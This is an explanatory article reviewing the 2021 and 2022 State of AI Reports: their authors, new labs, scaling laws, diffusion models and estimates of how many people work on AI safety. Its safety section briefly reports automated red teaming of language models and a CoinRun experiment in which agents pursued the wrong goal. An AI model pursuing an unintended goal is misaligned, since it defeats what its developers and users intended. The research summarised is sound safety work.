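# The State of AI Reports of 2021 and 2022: scaling, new labs and the count of AI safety researchers

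## The two reports, their authors and the new labs they covered

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck that surveys a year of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The investor Nathan Benaich has published it annually since 2018. Ian Hogarth, also an investor, co-wrote the editions from 2018 to 2022, and Benaich has been the sole author since then, according to Benaich's reference text on the *State of AI Report*. The editions of 12 October 2021 and 11 October 2022 were the last two before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Both include estimates of how few people worked on AI safety, which other writers later repeated.

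A typical slide has a headline that states a finding, a few bullet points and a chart. Most slides summarize someone else's paper, product launch or funding round, which readers can check against the original source. A handful, including the 2021 counts of safety researchers, rest on the authors' own research, and readers can judge those only by what the authors disclosed about their method.

### Authors, reviewers and self-graded predictions

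Hogarth and Benaich (2021) describe their backgrounds in *State of AI Report*. Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and has a doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and had by then invested in more than 100 start-ups. They turned to doctoral students for technical help. Othmane Sebbouh, who studied machine learning in Paris, worked on both the 2021 and 2022 editions. Nitarshan Rajkumar of the University of Cambridge joined for the 2022 edition, and Benaich and Hogarth thanked him in their launch post, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* (2022), for support "particularly on AI Safety".

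Outside experts read drafts. Hogarth and Benaich (2022) named six reviewers in *State of AI Report*, including Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and two AI policy specialists, Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung. Such review is a useful check on a summary of other people's work, though it is less strict than a journal's anonymous refereeing.

Each deck ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The authors grade their own predictions in the following year's deck and give a short reason for each grade. An accuracy page from the State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Of the eight predictions from 2021, four were hits and four were misses.

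Two of those four hits look generous. One prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing score on a standard test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. Google's MaxViT scored 89.53% with about a fifth of them, and Hogarth and Benaich marked the prediction "Yes" because it "almost matched" the record. The other was that AI agents of a certain design would surpass people in large and rich game environments. Hogarth and Benaich based that "Yes" on a model that DeepMind had not trained in the way the prediction required, and on a Geneva model that beat humans at 10 of 26 Atari games. Because they printed their reasons, readers can regrade the predictions. If both counted as partial hits, the 2021 score would fall from 50% to about 38%.

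### Basic terms

Both reports discuss large language models throughout. These are neural networks with billions of parameters, trained to predict text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and people often measure a model's size by how many it has. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's guess at the next piece of text with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers count the text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word.

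Bigger models, more text and more computing power cost money, so developers want to know in advance how much they will help. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from those three quantities. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable, as opposed to safer. Some laboratories do it with the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the 2022 glossary describes as future machines that could match and then exceed human ability across all economically valuable tasks.

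### Safety: from five slides to a section

The 2021 report had no separate section on AI safety. It covered the subject on slides 155 to 159, in the "Politics" section, between the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google and DeepMind's failed attempt to gain independence from Google. The first slide presents a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate was that by 2052 someone would be willing and able to train a single AI model with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. The second covers a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, 68% of whom wanted safety to have a higher priority, compared with 49% in a 2016 survey. Two slides give counts of safety researchers, and the last introduces new groups such as the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research. The slides cover who worked on safety and when it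 might matter, but don't explain any experiments.

The 2022 report has a separate section on safety, slides 94 to 106, and no longer has a section on talent. Safety's share of the deck rose from under 3% to about 11%. The new section begins with old warnings from Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, then covers the British government's AI strategy, opinion surveys, staffing and money. Six slides on technical research follow.

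Two of them concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to adjust a language model after its main training. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The language model is then trained further to give answers that the reward model rates highly. OpenAI used the method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power of the original training, and users on average preferred the result. Hogarth and Benaich filed this under alignment, but it also made a better product, so the line between safety and capabilities research was already hard to draw here.

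Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. DeepMind automated it by using one language model to write prompts meant to draw unsafe replies from another, and a separate classifier to flag those replies. Anthropic used human attackers and found that, among models trained with human feedback, larger models were harder to attack.

The slide on mechanistic interpretability covers attempts to work out, part by part, what computation a network has learned. Researchers at Anthropic had found "induction heads" in small language models. These components recognize when a sequence from earlier in a text starts again, and complete it. They appear during an abrupt phase of training, at the same time as the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The researchers hypothesized that induction heads account for most of that ability in large models too, though the evidence was firmer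 for small ones.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In the experiment that Hogarth and Benaich chose, agents learned to play a video game called CoinRun, where a coin always lay at the end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward during training, so the score could not show which goal an agent had learned. The last technical slide describes Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers labelled every possible action for its morality.

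The meaning of "safety" also changed between the editions. The 2021 glossary doesn't define it, but on the survey slide Hogarth and Benaich repeated the survey team's broad definition, the effort to see AI "deployed in ways that do not harm humanity". Alignment was a field within safety that studied how to give increasingly powerful AI systems goals that match humanity's. A footnote to the counts separates "long-term" alignment research from wider safety work on nearer-term issues. The 2022 glossary defines AI safety as a field concerned with "the catastrophic risks which future AI could pose to humanity", so safety in the 2022 report means roughly what long-term alignment meant in the 2021 report. A biased hiring tool, for example, would be a safety problem under the 2021 definition but not the 2022 one. Neither glossary defines alignment, and by 2022 Hogarth and Benaich also used the word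 for making present-day chat models follow instructions.

On the staffing slide, the authors estimated that 300 researchers worked full-time on safety and called the field "extremely neglected". Neglectedness is how few people or resources a problem receives, and people usually cite it as a reason to think that one more person would help a lot. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of labour equal to one person working full time. The authors also reported on the slide that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had begun to spend half of his time on safety research, so he counts as one person in a headcount but half an FTE.

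### The new labs

The 2021 deck introduces three young organisations under the label "AI Governance", directly after the slide on DeepMind and Google. The order makes sense because both topics concern who should control powerful AI. DeepMind's founders had reportedly argued that no single company should, and Google had reportedly blocked the legal structure they wanted. Each of the three new organisations had a different answer.

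Anthropic got two slides. Its leader, Dario Amodei, had headed OpenAI's work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hogarth and Benaich listed seven more people who had left OpenAI to found or join the company:

- Daniela Amodei, who had been vice-president for safety
- Jack Clark, the former policy director
- Chris Olah, known for research on the inner workings of neural networks
- Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann, who had worked on research, safety and engineering

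The company had raised $124 million from investors with an interest in AI safety, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. It had registered as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. The authors quoted the *Financial Times* on a further safeguard, a committee of people unconnected to the company or its backers that would have the final say on matters such as board membership.

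The headline on both slides presents Anthropic as a potential "third pole" for AGI research. The authors did not name the other two there, but their prediction for the coming year shows that they meant OpenAI and DeepMind. They expected Anthropic to establish itself by publishing something "on the level of GPT, Dota, AlphaGo". OpenAI built GPT and the Dota-playing system, and DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go.

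In 2022 they graded that prediction "No", with the comment "Not yet". Anthropic's work appears on three slides of the new safety section, but they evidently did not consider its work on induction heads comparable to AlphaGo. The current scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), still correctly lists the prediction as a miss, because it covered twelve months. Its direction was right, since Anthropic had become a leading rival of OpenAI and Google DeepMind by late 2026.

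EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who gathered on the chat platform Discord in July 2020, after OpenAI made GPT-3 available only as a paid service. The group wanted to build open models that anyone could inspect. They argued, partly on safety grounds, that outsiders need access to models because the firms selling them have reasons to play down the risks. Within about a year they had released models of 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters and The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text for training.

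The company Hugging Face led BigScience, a year-long workshop that began in May 2021. It had time on a French state supercomputer and, by that September, 600 researchers from 50 countries. Hogarth and Benaich called it a hybrid. It shared EleutherAI's commitment to open release but was more orderly, with working groups and scheduled meetings, and was modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

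The 2022 report also covered new labs. Stability AI and Midjourney became known for their image generators. Hogarth and Benaich called Conjecture, a London start-up led by the EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy, the first well-funded start-up to work only on alignment. Conjecture's working assumption was that AGI would arrive within five years and, on the current path, would be catastrophic for humanity. It had also published a policy on withholding "infohazards", findings that could do harm if they spread, whereas EleutherAI had released its models openly.

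### Hogarth's stake in Anthropic

Both editions list Hogarth as an investor in Anthropic. The declaration is on slide 186 in 2021, 24 slides after the pages on the company, and on slide 111 in 2022. The Anthropic slides themselves don't mention it. Benaich describes the series as independent, by which he means that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. That definition allows an author to own part of a company the series covers.

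Hogarth's stake is no reason to doubt the facts on those slides, because others could check who left OpenAI, how much money the company raised and what legal form it took. The "No" in the 2022 report also went against his interest.

Several of the reports' judgements favoured Anthropic. "Third pole" was a generous description of a company that had yet to publish a landmark result. By the authors' own count, Anthropic had the highest share of staff working on alignment among seven organisations, at 42%. The 2022 report's funding chart puts Anthropic's fundraising under safety and that of Cohere, Adept and other AI start-ups under capabilities, although Anthropic was also training large language models. The 2022 report also revisited a failed prediction from 2019, that a major AI company would substantially change its governance, and marked it "Yes" because Anthropic had set itself up as a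 public benefit corporation. A new company's choice of legal form doesn't meet that prediction, and the State of AI Report scorecard still lists it as a miss.

None of this proves that money shaped the coverage. A later grade suggests a simpler explanation, which is a habit of counting all of Anthropic's money as safety money. The State of AI Report 2022 predicted that dedicated alignment organisations would attract more than $100 million within a year, and the prediction was graded correct because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. Hogarth was no longer a co-author by then, so the habit outlasted the declared conflict of interest. It needs correcting whatever its cause.

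## What the reports said about scaling and diffusion models

### Transformers and national language models in 2021

The main technical theme of the 2021 report was the spread of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-3. Its attention layers learn which parts of an input matter most for the task. Researchers first used it on text, but by 2021 it also worked well on other kinds of data. Google's Vision Transformer cut an image into small square patches and processed them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It set a record on ImageNet, a standard test, by labelling 90.45% of images correctly. A hybrid of the transformer and an older design later beat it narrowly. Transformers also set records in speech recognition and in the analysis of 3D scans.

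Hogarth and Benaich concluded that the transformer was becoming a general-purpose architecture, but they also included evidence that some of its apparent advantage came from its training. Google researchers gave a convolutional network, an older design, the same kind of preliminary training on large amounts of text that transformers receive, and it beat a leading transformer on seven of eight language tasks.

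Language models had also become national projects. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built Wudao, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The South Korean company Naver trained HyperCLOVA, a model with 204 billion parameters, on Korean text, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha announced a model for five European languages. Hogarth and Benaich called Wudao the largest language model in any language. It was the largest by parameter count, but as a mixture-of-experts model it used only some of its parameters for each token, so it needed much less computing power than a dense model of the same size.

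Making language models larger had not improved their reasoning much. Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored between 3% and 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems written in ordinary language. The larger versions did better, but the gain was small given that the largest had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. A computer science doctoral student with no particular interest in mathematics scored 40%. Results were also poor in programming, where every model scored well below 5% on the harder problems in the APPS benchmark.

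On TruthfulQA, a test about subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, the best model gave truthful answers 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. One plausible reason is that a model trained to predict human text also learns common human mistakes, and a larger model learns them better. However, the test used questions written to fool the largest GPT-3, and large models were fairly truthful on ordinary trivia. The result is therefore good evidence that size alone doesn't remove popular misconceptions, but only weak evidence that larger models are less truthful in general.

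### From model size to training data

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that gave developers a reason to keep making models bigger. The laws implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens of text, whatever the model's size.

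Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind checked that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the computing power should make both about 3.2 times larger.

Hoffmann's team gave two reasons for the disagreement. The first was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, on a schedule that should finish when the data runs out. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all models, so its results for shorter training runs came from models still partway through the schedule. These models performed worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, so Kaplan's team underestimated how well a model could do with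 less data. According to Hoffmann's team, this contributed to the mistaken conclusion that size should grow faster than data. The second reason was that many of the models Kaplan's team tested had fewer than 100 million parameters, and trends among very small models don't extend reliably to large ones.

A rule of thumb makes the trade-off concrete. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much work again. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

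6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations

Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The two budgets are close, and the paper treats them as equal, but the number of tokens per parameter rose from about 1 to 20. The table shows the same calculations for other models of the period, using the sizes and token counts that Hoffmann and colleagues list.

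| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
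| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The paper also has a formula for a model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never completely predictable. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. For Gopher, the size penalty is about 0.05 and the data penalty is 0.25, so making the model larger could have helped very little. For Chinchilla, the penalties are about 0.08 and 0.16, so it gained more from the extra text than it lost by being smaller.

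Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on benchmarks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. On a set of tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, it scored 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also needed less computation to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

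The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team had also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The new optimizer did better in separate small tests, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably came from that change. In a smaller, better-controlled experiment, the researchers trained two models with the same budget of 10²¹ operations, one with the 4.7 billion parameters that OpenAI's formula recommended and one with 2.8 billion, and the smaller model performed better.

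The exact ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain than the direction. Hoffmann's team estimated it in three ways. For a model of 67 billion parameters, two of the methods gave 1.5 and 1.7 trillion tokens, but the third, a fitted formula, gave 4.1 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by other researchers, partly reconstructed the data and found the formula's published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Its new fit agreed with the first two methods, which supports the figure of roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

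Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA without examples in its prompt, against 29.5% for Gopher on the same version of the test. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as evidence that better modelling of the training text can by itself improve truthfulness, contrary to what the test's designers had found.

Hogarth and Benaich summarized the main finding correctly in 2022, but some of their numbers were wrong. Slide 26 gives Gopher 230 billion parameters, which is a misprint, since slide 34 has the correct 280 billion and slide 26 itself describes Chinchilla as four times smaller than Gopher. Slide 34 wrongly gives LaMDA 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG 137 billion. The Chinchilla paper lists 137 billion for LaMDA and 530 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG.

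The State of AI Report 2022 predicted that within a year someone would train a leading language model on ten times Chinchilla's data, "proving data-set scaling vs. parameter scaling". The evidence didn't support treating the two as alternatives, because Hoffmann's team had found that dataset size and parameter count should grow together.

In the 2023 report, Benaich graded the prediction "YES" and commented "We don't know for sure", though "Unresolved" would have been a better grade. He relied on leaks that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 9.3 times Chinchilla's total and just short of the predicted ten. The leaks also described GPT-4 as having eight sets of 220 billion parameters, far more than Chinchilla, so even if true they couldn't show that data mattered more than size. The largest confirmed training set Benaich cited was 2 trillion tokens, for Meta's Llama 2.

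The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was trained on about 29 tokens per parameter, well above Chinchilla's 20. Hoffmann's team looked only for the best model a fixed training budget could produce, and their ratio ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. If millions of people will use a model, it can be cheaper overall to train a small one for much longer than the ratio recommends. The 2022 formula also doesn't cover learning while a model is answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of learning plays a growing role.

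### Emergent abilities and the jump in mathematics

A scaling law predicts a model's average error on text, but it doesn't directly predict what the model can do. Slide 27 of the 2022 report covers emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Its charts show small models scoring close to zero on tasks such as arithmetic, and larger ones abruptly improving. Hogarth and Benaich saw this as a safety problem, because developers can't easily test for a harmful ability they don't expect.

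They also raised the possible objection that the jump might come partly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. Steady improvement on each token then looks like a sudden leap in the score. If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, it will answer about 0.1% of questions correctly (0.5¹⁰), which looks like no ability at all. At 80% per token the score is about 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%.

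Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford developed this objection in 2023. According to Benaich's summary that year, more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring methods, both with sharp cut-offs. When the Stanford team switched to measures that give partial credit, the improvement became gradual.

This weakens the claim that abilities appear without warning, since a developer with a finer measure could have seen them coming. But the safety concern on the slide still holds in a narrower form. The all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, because a program may be useless until it works, and can then do damage. It is also hard to choose a finer measure in advance for an ability that nobody has thought of.

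The most striking surprise of 2022 was in mathematics, where Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH. The previous best was about 7%, and forecasters had expected 13% for the year. Google built Minerva by training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on a further 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Researchers prompted Minerva to write out its intermediate steps, had it solve each problem many times, and took the most common answer. Scale was therefore only part of the explanation. Chinchilla had been trained on more general text than Gopher, but this had not helped it with advanced mathematics, and it scored lower than Gopher on the college mathematics questions in MMLU.

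MATH checks only the final answer, so Minerva could earn credit for a correct answer with faulty reasoning. Benaich and Hogarth (2022), in *State of AI Report 2022*, contrast Minerva with an OpenAI system that solved two International Mathematical Olympiad problems by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. On the 2021 slide, Benaich and Hogarth had told readers not to expect language models to help with their mathematics tests. A year later, a model had beaten the doctoral student's 40%. Later models moved from competition problems to research mathematics.

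### How diffusion models work

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise step by step, so it can turn random noise into an image. Hogarth and Benaich explained this in words, but the standard formulas make the steps clearer.

**Adding noise.** Take a training image x₀, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

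Here t is the step number and aₜ sets how much of the image remains. The value of aₜ starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the last version is almost pure noise. This stage needs no learning.

**Learning to predict the noise.** The network receives the noisy image xₜ and the step number, and produces an estimate ε̂ of the noise. In a text-to-image model it also receives the caption. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the real noise and the estimate:

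loss = ‖ε − ε̂‖²

Since the computer added the noise itself, it always knows the right answer, and nobody has to label the noise by hand.

**Sampling.** To make a new image, the computer starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step it estimates the noise, removes some of it and usually adds a little fresh noise z:

xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − (1 − bₜ) / √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂] / √bₜ + σₜ · z

In this formula, bₜ = aₜ / aₜ₋₁ and σₜ sets the amount of fresh noise. Many small steps work better than one large one because a very noisy image could have come from many pictures. A single guess would be a blurred average of them, whereas gradual steps let the model settle on one. Taking more steps is slower, because the network has to run at each one.

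Stable Diffusion saves time by working on a compressed version of the image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, which a separate network, the encoder, reduces to 16,384. Diffusion runs on this shorter list, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

**Classifier-free guidance.** This technique makes the image follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the computer exaggerates the difference:

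ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + w · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

If w is 1, the result is the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Higher values generally give images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

The 2021 report covered diffusion models on one slide, number 36. The established alternative was the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models were slower but easier to train, and they had produced better ImageNet pictures at every resolution from 64 by 64 pixels to 512 by 512. The best-known image generator in the report, OpenAI's DALL-E, was instead a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that produced an image as a sequence of tokens.

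By the October 2022 report, diffusion had four slides, 30 to 33, and Hogarth and Benaich called it the "undisputable" leader in text-to-image generation. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion all used it. "Undisputable" was a little strong, because the next slide includes Google's Parti, which generated images as sequences of tokens instead of using diffusion, and whose larger versions could spell words in those images. Still, most of the prominent systems used diffusion, and it was spreading to video, audio and molecular design. Meta and Google presented video generators within a week of each other that September.

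### New image labs, open models and the universities

Two small companies, Stability AI and Midjourney, had image generators that rivalled those of the big laboratories. Midjourney was reportedly already profitable. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's parameters for anyone to download and sold access to the model through its own service. Investors valued the company at $1 billion by the time of the report, according to the press summary *AI's Year in Review*.

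Stable Diffusion cost less than $600,000 to train, which suggested that a leading model no longer required the budget of a technology giant. But that figure covers only training, and a newcomer could not have entered the field for $600,000 without the other resources Stability AI had. The company had obtained 4,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and it drew on the work of CompVis, a university research group, and LAION, a volunteer project that had collected 5 billion pairs of images and captions.

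Hogarth and Benaich also measured how long it took outsiders to produce open equivalents of leading closed models. They counted 14 months for GPT-3 and 15 for DALL-E. They noted that the open models were not necessarily replicas, and the figures depend on what counts as an equivalent. Fourteen months after GPT-3's release in June 2020, EleutherAI's largest open model had 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The first open model on their timeline to match GPT-3's size was Meta's OPT, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. The gap was closing fast in image generation, where Stable Diffusion appeared four months after DALL-E 2.

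The gap in language models did not keep shrinking. In the 2023 report, Benaich described a "capabilities chasm" between GPT-4 and the best open alternatives. The gap later narrowed again, and according to the State of AI Report website, the open model DeepSeek-R1 surpassed OpenAI's o1.

The 2021 report cited research showing that since 2012 large technology companies had increasingly published alone or with elite universities, and that access to computing power helped explain the pattern. A year later Hogarth and Benaich reported that the computing power used in large AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, doubling about every six and a half months. Over the same period, academia's share of those experiments fell from about 60% to almost none.

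The report names one exception to "almost none", the 130-billion-parameter model GLM-130B from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Volunteer and mixed groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience filled part of the gap. The American government had set up a task force on shared computing for researchers, but its final report was not due until December 2022.

The percentage covers only the largest projects, so it is weak evidence of where ideas came from. CompVis helped develop the method behind Stable Diffusion, but a company supplied the chips. Hogarth and Benaich listed AI safety among the fields that would suffer from this divide. Academics who can't train large models depend on companies or open releases for models to study, and some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers may appear only in large models.

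## What the counts of safety researchers measured

Hogarth and Benaich made four statements about how many people worked on AI safety, two in the 2021 deck and two around the launch of the 2022 edition. Each is about a different group.

| Figure | Where it appeared | Kind of work | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 2021 deck, slide 7 | AI safety, full-time | Researchers at "the major AI labs" |
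| Fewer than 100 | 2021 deck, slide 157 | Long-term AI alignment | Researchers at seven leading organisations |
| About 300 | 2022 deck, slide 98 | AI safety, full-time | Researchers anywhere |
| About 300 | 2022 launch post | AI safety | Researchers "at large AI labs" |

### The two counts of 2021

The lower figure comes from the 2021 executive summary, where Hogarth and Benaich did not name the major labs or cite a source. The higher figure, in the heading of slide 157, comes from the team's own research and covers only long-term alignment. The chart shows industry labs in blue and academic labs in red.

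The figures are consistent, since any number below 50 is also below 100. But nobody who knew that a total was under 50 would report it as under 100, so the figures probably describe two different totals. The change of terms can't explain the gap. In the 2021 report, alignment is only one part of safety, so a count of safety researchers should be higher than a count of alignment researchers.

A better explanation is that "major AI labs" meant only companies, and that the academic labs on the chart made up the difference. The authors may also have applied the full-time condition only to the lower figure, so that a professor who spent half the week on alignment would count only toward the higher one. The text of the slides doesn't show which explanation is right, because it gives no number for any single organisation.

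On slide 158, Hogarth and Benaich gave shares of total headcount instead. Anthropic had the highest share, 42%, followed by "HCAI" with 36%. "HCAI" is probably a mistake for CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which mainly studies alignment. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has similar initials, but it covers so many subjects that a third of its staff could hardly have worked on long-term alignment. Hogarth added two more shares from the same research in a *Financial Times* essay of April 2023, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He wrote that 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment.

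A lab can have a high share of alignment researchers but a small alignment team. Hogarth and Benaich described DeepMind's alignment team as the largest, though it made up only 2% of the company, compared with 42% at Anthropic. For DeepMind's team to be larger than Anthropic's, DeepMind needed more than 21 times as many employees, which is quite possible because Anthropic was less than a year old.

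Anthropic's share also depends heavily on who counts as an alignment researcher. DeepMind had a separate alignment team with a named leader. Anthropic described the whole company as an "AI safety and research company", so someone had to decide whether an engineer who built its training systems was working on alignment. In a company of 40 people, reclassifying four of them changes the share by ten percentage points. Hogarth and Benaich didn't publish their rule for classifying researchers. This matters more than usual because Hogarth had invested in Anthropic.

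Hogarth's essay also described the count of fewer than 100 as covering "the core AGI labs", although the chart included academic groups. The figure still holds for the labs alone, because if fewer than 100 people work at all seven organisations, fewer than 100 work at any selection of them. By contrast, an estimate of "about 300" can be right for a whole field but badly wrong for part of it.

### The source of the 300

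In the launch post for the 2022 report, Benaich and Hogarth wrote of 300 safety researchers "now working at large AI labs, compared to under 100" in the previous report. On slide 98 of the deck, published the same day, they gave the figure of 300 without restricting it to labs or comparing it with 2021. The slide also covers new non-profits, an online course with more than 750 participants and scholarships for doctoral students.

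The slide's source note credits the figure of 300 to a profile of AI risk by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. According to Stephen McAleese's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), 80,000 Hours used data from a database called AI Watch to estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

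The 80,000 Hours estimate covered people in the whole field, wherever they worked. It also had a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500, which Hogarth and Benaich left out. If the true number was near 100, there may have been almost no growth since 2021, even if the launch post's comparison was valid.

The slide doesn't cite McAleese's own estimate as its source, though he published it on 28 September 2022, thirteen days before the deck, and it also included a figure of about 300. His 300 covered only technical researchers. He counted about 100 non-technical researchers as well, so his figure for the whole field was 400.

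The State of AI website's page for the 2022 edition no longer includes the mistaken claim about 300 researchers at large labs. It now has the caption "A small field attracts more people" beside slide 98 and gives no number. Benaich and Hogarth don't mention a correction there, and they link to the original launch post, which still has the old wording.

Slide 98 also compares safety with machine learning as a whole, in a chart marked "30x". The speaker notes show how the authors got the larger number. They collected names from the online poster lists of three machine learning conferences and counted each name once. For NeurIPS, one of the biggest, this gave 8,872 people:

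8,872 / 300 ≈ 30

The chart compares one year's authors at a single conference with an estimate of everyone working full-time on safety. Many conference authors are students or have other duties, which makes the ratio too high, but most machine learning researchers don't present at NeurIPS in a given year, which makes it too low. The main point still holds, though the slide's phrase "orders of magnitude fewer researchers" slightly overstates a factor of 30.

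### How McAleese counted

McAleese's post is more useful than the 80,000 Hours figure for checking the launch post because it gives a separate estimate for each organisation. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, a definition that excludes work on bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers, and gave his counts in full-time equivalents.

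For each organisation he gave a best estimate, with low and high bounds meant as a 95% confidence interval. His most reliable evidence was an organisation's own list of researchers. He also asked people who worked there, counted the people named on publications and, as the least reliable method, used staff numbers from LinkedIn. For DeepMind he counted the different people named on publications tagged as safety research. For OpenAI he first had to decide by hand which publications were about safety. Counting authors can give too high a number, because it includes people who helped with one safety paper and otherwise worked on capabilities, or too low a number, because it misses people who hadn't published yet.

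The technical estimates add up to 277, with bounds of 99 and 558. The non-technical ones add up to 86, with bounds of 41 and 203. McAleese rounded the totals to 300 and 100. He added up all the low bounds and all the high bounds separately, so his ranges describe cases in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the range for technical researchers would narrow to roughly 200 to 375. The real range is probably wider than that but narrower than McAleese's, since a different definition of safety would change many of the estimates at once.

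Readers of the post challenged several of the estimates, and McAleese revised the tables. One reader argued that the non-technical total, then 93, should be about 55. McAleese removed two organisations, BERI and SERI, which had no full-time non-technical safety researchers. He also cut the estimates for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and the research group Epoch from 10 to 4 each. He kept 10 for CSET, a policy institute in Washington, although the reader reported hearing that it had "well under 10" people focused on safety. He raised other estimates, including those for non-technical staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, which went from 5 to 10 each.

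Double counting was a bigger problem. McAleese had included authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, as a separate group. A reader looked at the year's top posts and found that four or five of the authors already worked for organisations in the table. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months. He replaced the group with a row called "Other", containing about 80 people who worked for none of the listed organisations. They included independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. This row is the largest in the table, with 29% of all the technical researchers. Its lower and upper bounds are 15 and 150.

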